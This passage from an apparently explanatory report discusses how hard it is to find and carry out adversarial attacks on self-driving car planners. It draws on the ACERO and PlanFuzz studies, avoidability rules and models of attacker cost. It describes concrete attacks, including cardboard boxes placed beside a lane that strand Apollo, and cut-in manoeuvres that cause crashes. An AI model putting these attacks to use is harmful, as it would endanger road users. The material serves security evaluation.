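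$$P(\text{crash}) = \zeta\left(1 + \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the curve and $\xi$ its shape. If $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $\zeta e^{-u/\sigma}$.

The estimated crash rate is very sensitive to the shape parameter $\xi$. Suppose 5% of drives have a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, and $\sigma$ is 0.3 seconds. If $\xi$ is 0, the estimate is one crash in about 3,000 drives. If $\xi$ is 0.1, it is one in about 1,150, and if $\xi$ is −0.1, it is one in about 20,500. If $\xi$ is −0.2, the estimated probability of a crash is zero. A tester with a few hundred drives would have only a dozen or so near misses to tell these shapes apart.

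*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that estimates of collision probability from recorded driving also depend strongly on which measure of danger the tester chooses. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes studies that fitted such curves to near misses recorded by drones, roadside cameras and automated vehicles. Those studies, like the one with simulated traffic, estimate how often crashes happen in ordinary traffic.

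Extending the curve also assumes that near misses and crashes have the same causes. Böhme discusses an old objection to reasoning this way about software. The computer scientist John Rushby argued that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because it responds smoothly to changes in load, but a program can behave quite differently after a tiny change in its input. Böhme answers that newer statistical methods, such as those that count species, do not need smooth behaviour. Extreme value theory, however, needs the curve to continue smoothly up to the collision. If a planner keeps a safe distance whenever it detects the car ahead but doesn't brake at all when it fails to detect it, its ordinary drives may contain no near misses that point to the crash.

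A guided search makes extrapolation harder, because it produces near misses far more often than its starting distribution would. A curve fitted to those near misses depends on the search method as well as the planner, so another adversary would produce a different curve.

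## What does effort in simulation say about an attacker on the road?

Search effort in a simulator shows how hard an attack is to discover. A real attacker also has to get the planner's software or something similar, carry out the attack in traffic and avoid getting caught, and a count of simulated attempts doesn't measure how hard those steps are. But once someone discovers an attack, other people can copy it without repeating the search.

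### What should count as a successful attack?

A search stops at its first success, so the number of attempts depends on what the tester counts as a success. In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023) count other safety violations as well as crashes. Their tool, ACERO, steers one car near a self-driving car in the CARLA simulator and looks for manoeuvres that make the self-driving car break one of seven safety requirements. The self-driving car must stay in its lane, keep out of restricted areas such as pavements, and follow the car ahead at a safe distance. It must also respond to obstacles in the road, vehicles cutting in, oncoming vehicles that come too close, and moving road users such as cyclists and pedestrians.

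In 7,000 test cases against two open-source driving systems, openpilot and Autoware, ACERO caused 341 violations, 250 of which ended in a collision. In the other 91, openpilot left its lane without hitting anything. Openpilot left its lane in about one in ten of the lane-keeping tests but collided in only one in a hundred, so counting only collisions would make it look ten times as hard to defeat.

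The attacking car must follow seven rules. It must obey traffic signals and speed limits, drive on the correct side of the road, and never brake and accelerate at the same time. It can use at most 60% of its full throttle, braking or steering. It must keep a safe distance when following another vehicle or changing lanes, and it must not crash. These rules prevent the attacker from ramming the other car, and they let the attacker claim afterwards that nothing was deliberate.

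Song and colleagues sorted the 341 violations into 28 manoeuvres and looked for the cause of each. In 13, the attacking car blocked the other car's view. In 10, the perception software made some other mistake, such as losing track of an obstacle. The planner was at fault in only 5. ACERO's results therefore depend at least as much on a car's cameras and perception software as on its planner.

Attackers may also want something other than a crash, such as stranding a robotaxi outside a fire station. A planner that stopped whenever it was in doubt would be very easy to strand, even though it would be very hard to trick into a collision. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) looks for stranding attacks with a tool called PlanFuzz. Blocking the road would stop any car, so an attack counts only if the planner stops or gives up a manoeuvre because of objects it should ignore, such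 as boxes and bicycles off the road, pedestrians who show no sign of crossing, and cars that are merely following.

PlanFuzz found nine such flaws in Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, and seven of them could make the car stop permanently. One arose because Apollo keeps 0.4 metres clear of any stationary object beside its path. If an attacker puts a cardboard box just outside each edge of a 2.7-metre lane, Apollo treats only 1.9 metres of the lane as usable. The car is 2.11 metres wide, so it stops and stays there although the lane is empty, and a tester who counted only collisions would miss the failure.

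### Could the planner have avoided it?

When an attack ends in a collision, the tester still has to decide whether the planner was to blame. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* describes a large-scale search through simulated junctions that separates avoidable accidents from unavoidable ones to find defects in a particular planner.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* defines an attack as avoidable if the vehicle could have carried on as planned until 0.6 seconds after the attack became observable and still have avoided every collision and stayed on the road. Collisions in which another car hits the vehicle from behind don't count. If the attacker brakes in front of the vehicle, the attack becomes observable when the attacker starts to slow at more than 2 m/s² and keeps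 doing so for at least 0.4 seconds.

The study's software computes a safe response with full knowledge of how the attacker will move, which no real planner has. As a check, the researchers also tried plain braking in the lane after the same delay. This prevented a collision in all 284 valid scenarios of their main comparison and never needed more than 2.0 m/s² of deceleration, which is gentle.

In 100 generated scenarios based on the nuScenes driving dataset, the learned planners Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner still failed 6% and 17% of the time, compared with 0% and 2% in the same scenes without the attack. A diffusion model generated those attack-free scenes, so the baseline is artificial traffic, not recorded drives.

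Some avoidable attacks are much harder to avoid than others. The researchers also generated harsher versions, in which the attacker brakes to a standstill and the vehicle has to react more strongly. The table shows how often each planner failed.

| Attack | Scenarios | Diffusion Planner, milder | Diffusion Planner, harsher | Flow Planner, milder | Flow Planner, harsher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
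| Braking ahead (nuScenes) | 64 | 8% | 11% | 13% | 42% |
| Braking ahead (CommonRoad) | 82 | 9% | 28% | 14% | 57% |
| Cutting in (nuScenes) | 62 | 2% | 15% | 9% | 58% |

The researchers did not search for either planner's weaknesses, but these failure rates show how much the search effort could depend on the choice of attacks. An adversary who picked cut-ins at random would need about 11 attempts on average to make Flow Planner fail with the milder set, but fewer than 2 with the harsher set, where the vehicle could still have avoided every attack.

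Whether a tester calls a crash avoidable also depends on the reaction delay and on how hard the vehicle can brake. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when another car suddenly blocks the lane 40 metres ahead. After a delay of 0.6 seconds, the vehicle has 28 metres left and must brake at 7.1 m/s² to stop in time. A tester who assumes that it can brake at 8 m/s² would call the crash avoidable, but one who uses the 7 m/s² limit of Warner and colleagues' truck would not. With a delay of one second, the vehicle would have to brake at 10 m/s², and both testers would call the crash unavoidable.

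Such a rule can also excuse a planner that drives carelessly before the attack. If the planner follows another car so closely that no reaction could prevent a crash, the crash counts as unavoidable, even though a planner that kept its distance would have had time to stop.

### What if the attacker is allowed to do more?

Allowing more kinds of disturbance can never increase the effort that the best adversary needs. Let $A$ be a set of permitted disturbances and $B$ a larger set that includes all of $A$. The highest failure probability in $B$, written $M_B$, is at least as high as the highest in $A$, written $M_A$. The best-informed adversary needs $1/M$ attempts on average, so

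$$\frac{1}{M_B} \leq \frac{1}{M_A}$$

This also holds for adversaries who don't know where the failures are, because they can ignore the extra disturbances and search only $A$.

Suppose the most effective lawful manoeuvre causes a crash on 10% of drives, and the most effective unlawful one on 50%. The best-informed adversary then needs 10 attempts on average if it must obey traffic law and 2 if it doesn't. A planner can therefore look more robust under ACERO's constraints than it would be against an attacker willing to break the law.

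When Song and colleagues removed their constraints, the crash rate rose. However, these were crashes with the attacking car itself, a kind of crash the constraints had ruled out. The increase may be due to the looser definition of success as much as to the attacker's extra freedom.

More options can make a particular search do worse, although they can't hurt the best adversary. PlanFuzz normally moves each object it generates to a place where the planner should ignore it. Without this step, it took 165 seconds on average to find a flaw instead of 46, presumably because it wasted time on placements where the planner should react to the object. A rise in measured effort after a tester loosens the rules is therefore a sign of a weak search rather than a robust planner.

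### Does the attack still work outside the original simulation?

An attack that works in one simulated drive may not work in another, let alone on a real road. Song and colleagues took one attack from each of their 28 groups and replayed it in 14 kinds of weather. On average, attacks on openpilot worked in 37% of the weather conditions and attacks on Autoware in 23%. Four attacks worked in none of the 14 conditions. One attack on openpilot worked only when the road was wet and the sun was overhead, because glare then hid the attacking car until it had cut in.

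They also imitated an imprecise human driver by adding random errors of up to 5% to every command. The attacks then worked in about 26% of the replays. If every attack had this chance, an attacker would need about four attempts on average to repeat an attack that had already worked in the simulator. The average would be higher if some attacks worked much less often than others. Failed attempts can also be dangerous for the attacker, whose car sometimes crashed into other vehicles when the weather disrupted its manoeuvre.

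Real cars may resist some of these attacks better than the simulated cars did, because the simulated cars had no automatic emergency braking. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it might prevent some of the collisions.

Attacks with stationary objects should be easier to reproduce, since nobody has to time a manoeuvre. Wan and colleagues marked out a 3.5-metre lane in a car park, put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it, and drove a real car along the lane by hand while recording sensor data. They then ran Autoware on the recordings, and its planner's output was a decision to stop in every frame. This is better evidence of a dangerous attack than MITRE's car-park test, where none of the three signs was known to cause unsafe driving. But Autoware was not controlling the car, so the recordings can't show how the rest of the drive would have gone.

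### Costs that a simulated attempt leaves out

Simulated attempts are cheap, at about 31 dollars for Warner and colleagues' 2,000 random drives. An attacker's other costs could easily be much higher.

Before making any attempts, the attacker needs a planner to test. Song and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which software the target uses and can run it in a simulator. PlanFuzz also needs the source code, and someone has to mark the relevant decisions in it, which took one of PlanFuzz's developers less than an hour. Apollo, Autoware and openpilot are open source, so access was free. To attack a commercial planner, someone would have to obtain a copy or practise on a substitute.

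It is unclear how well attacks developed on a substitute planner would work on the real one. Song and colleagues found no manoeuvre that caused a crash with both openpilot and Autoware, which suggests that attacks may not transfer easily. However, they tested the two systems against different safety requirements, so they were partly looking for different attacks.

Published search times can leave out some of an attacker's preparation. PlanFuzz's average search time of 46 seconds comes from runs that began in traffic scenes where it had already found a flaw. An attacker starting from scratch would first have to find such scenes among thousands of others.

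Equipment can cost almost nothing, as with the two cardboard boxes, or a lot, as with a device that sends false signals to a car's sensors. Being in the right place may be harder. One attack that Wan and colleagues describe needs a lane already blocked by something else, such as a parked truck, and another needs two drivers working together. In ACERO's cut-in tests without extra traffic, 30 of the 42 successful attacks began with the attacking car between 12 and 17 metres from its target. An attacker on a motorway has to find the target and get within that range, whereas a simulator can start the car there.

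A simulator can also return a scene to an earlier moment. ACERO uses this to try a command, reset the scene, try another, and keep the one that brings the target closest to a violation. Because each test case contains many such trials, ACERO took 243 seconds on average to generate a manoeuvre against openpilot, compared with 4 seconds for a version that chose commands without feedback. On the road, each trial would require a separate encounter with the target, under slightly different conditions.

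Every failed attempt on the road also carries a risk of getting caught. Let $q$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $r$ the chance that a failed attempt puts an end to the attacks, for instance because the police stop the attacker or the manufacturer notices. Each attempt ends the series in success with probability $q$ and in exposure with probability $(1-q)r$. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens will therefore succeed with probability

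$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)r}$$

Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught after each failed attempt. An attacker with a manoeuvre that works a quarter of the time has a 77% chance of causing a crash before getting caught. An attacker who tries random manoeuvres, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, has a 1% chance. So a search that needs 1,000 attempts is easy in a simulator but nearly hopeless on the road. Whether attackers can get hold of the planner, or a good enough copy, probably matters more than exactly how many simulated attempts they need.

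The feasibility ratings in ISO/SAE 21434 can reflect how long an attack takes, what the attacker must know about the component, and the expertise, equipment and window of opportunity the attack requires. Search effort mostly affects the time, so a precise count of attempts improves only part of the rating.

Now that the flaw is public, the attack with two boxes takes little time, expertise or equipment, and the attacker can choose the place and the hour. It would probably rate as highly feasible whether PlanFuzz had needed a minute or a week to find it. The advantage of counting attempts is that other people can repeat the count, whereas two engineers may well disagree about the size of a window of opportunity.

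### Using the same attack again

Attackers pay for discovery once, however often they use the result. Let $D$ be the cost of discovering an attack, $c$ the cost of one attempt on the road, and $q$ the chance that the attempt works. After $m$ successful attacks, the average cost of each one is about

$$\frac{D}{m} + \frac{c}{q}$$

Suppose an attempt on the road costs 50 dollars and works a quarter of the time, so each success costs 200 dollars on average, plus the cost of finding the attack. The table compares two planners, one of which takes ten times as much effort to search for attacks.

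| | Easier planner | Harder planner |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of discovery | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of one successful attack, including discovery | $1,200 | $10,200 |
| Average cost over 100 successful attacks | $210 | $300 |
| Cost for someone who copies the attack | $200 | $200 |

The planner that is harder to attack would be much better than the easier one at deterring someone who wanted to cause a single crash. Its advantage is small against a group planning a hundred attacks, and it has none against people who read about the attack online.

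Copying is a realistic concern because many cars can run the same software and updates don't always remove old flaws. Seven of the nine flaws that Wan and colleagues found were in both Apollo 3.0 and 5.0, and the team confirmed that all seven remained in version 6.0, then the latest.

The usual reply is that defenders can use a discovery too, because once developers know about an attack, they can change the software in every car so that the attack no longer works. For example, Song and colleagues traced one crash to an Autoware setting left at zero, which stopped the planner from adding a point at which to slow down. When they changed the setting to 3 and replayed the attack, the car avoided the crash.

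Developers can also search faster than most attackers, because they have the source code. PlanFuzz measures how close the planner's code came to making the wrong decision and uses this to choose its next test. When Wan and colleagues replaced this guidance with random sampling, the average time to find a flaw rose from 46 to 208 seconds.

This reply is convincing for simple mistakes, but many flaws have no simple fix. Only one of the nine flaws PlanFuzz found looked like an ordinary programming error. The other eight came from rules the developers had deliberately made cautious. To drive between the two boxes in a 2.7-metre lane, Apollo would have to reduce its clearance from 40 centimetres to less than 30, and it would then pass every other stationary object more closely too. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the clearance to the car's speed but leave the design to future work.

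Blocking a known attack also doesn't show how hard it is to find the next one. Song and colleagues report that, after correcting the Autoware setting, they replayed only the old manoeuvre. They would have to run the whole search again to find out how much more effort attacking the corrected planner takes.

Learned planners have no single setting to correct, so developers have to retrain them. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* tested retraining with Diffusion Planner. A version retrained only on its original kind of data failed on 36.8% of 616 difficult attacks. Adding generated attacks with safe responses to the training data lowered the failure rate to 34.0%. The rate fell to 24.2% when the responses also kept the vehicle 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead and the braking attacks were harsher.

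The researchers chose the test attacks partly because the version without generated attacks failed or nearly failed on them, which inflates the measured improvement. The most robust of these versions also drove more cautiously in ordinary scenes and covered about 3% less distance. An adversary picking at random from the 616 attacks would still need only about four attempts on average to make this version fail, compared with about three for the version without generated attacks.
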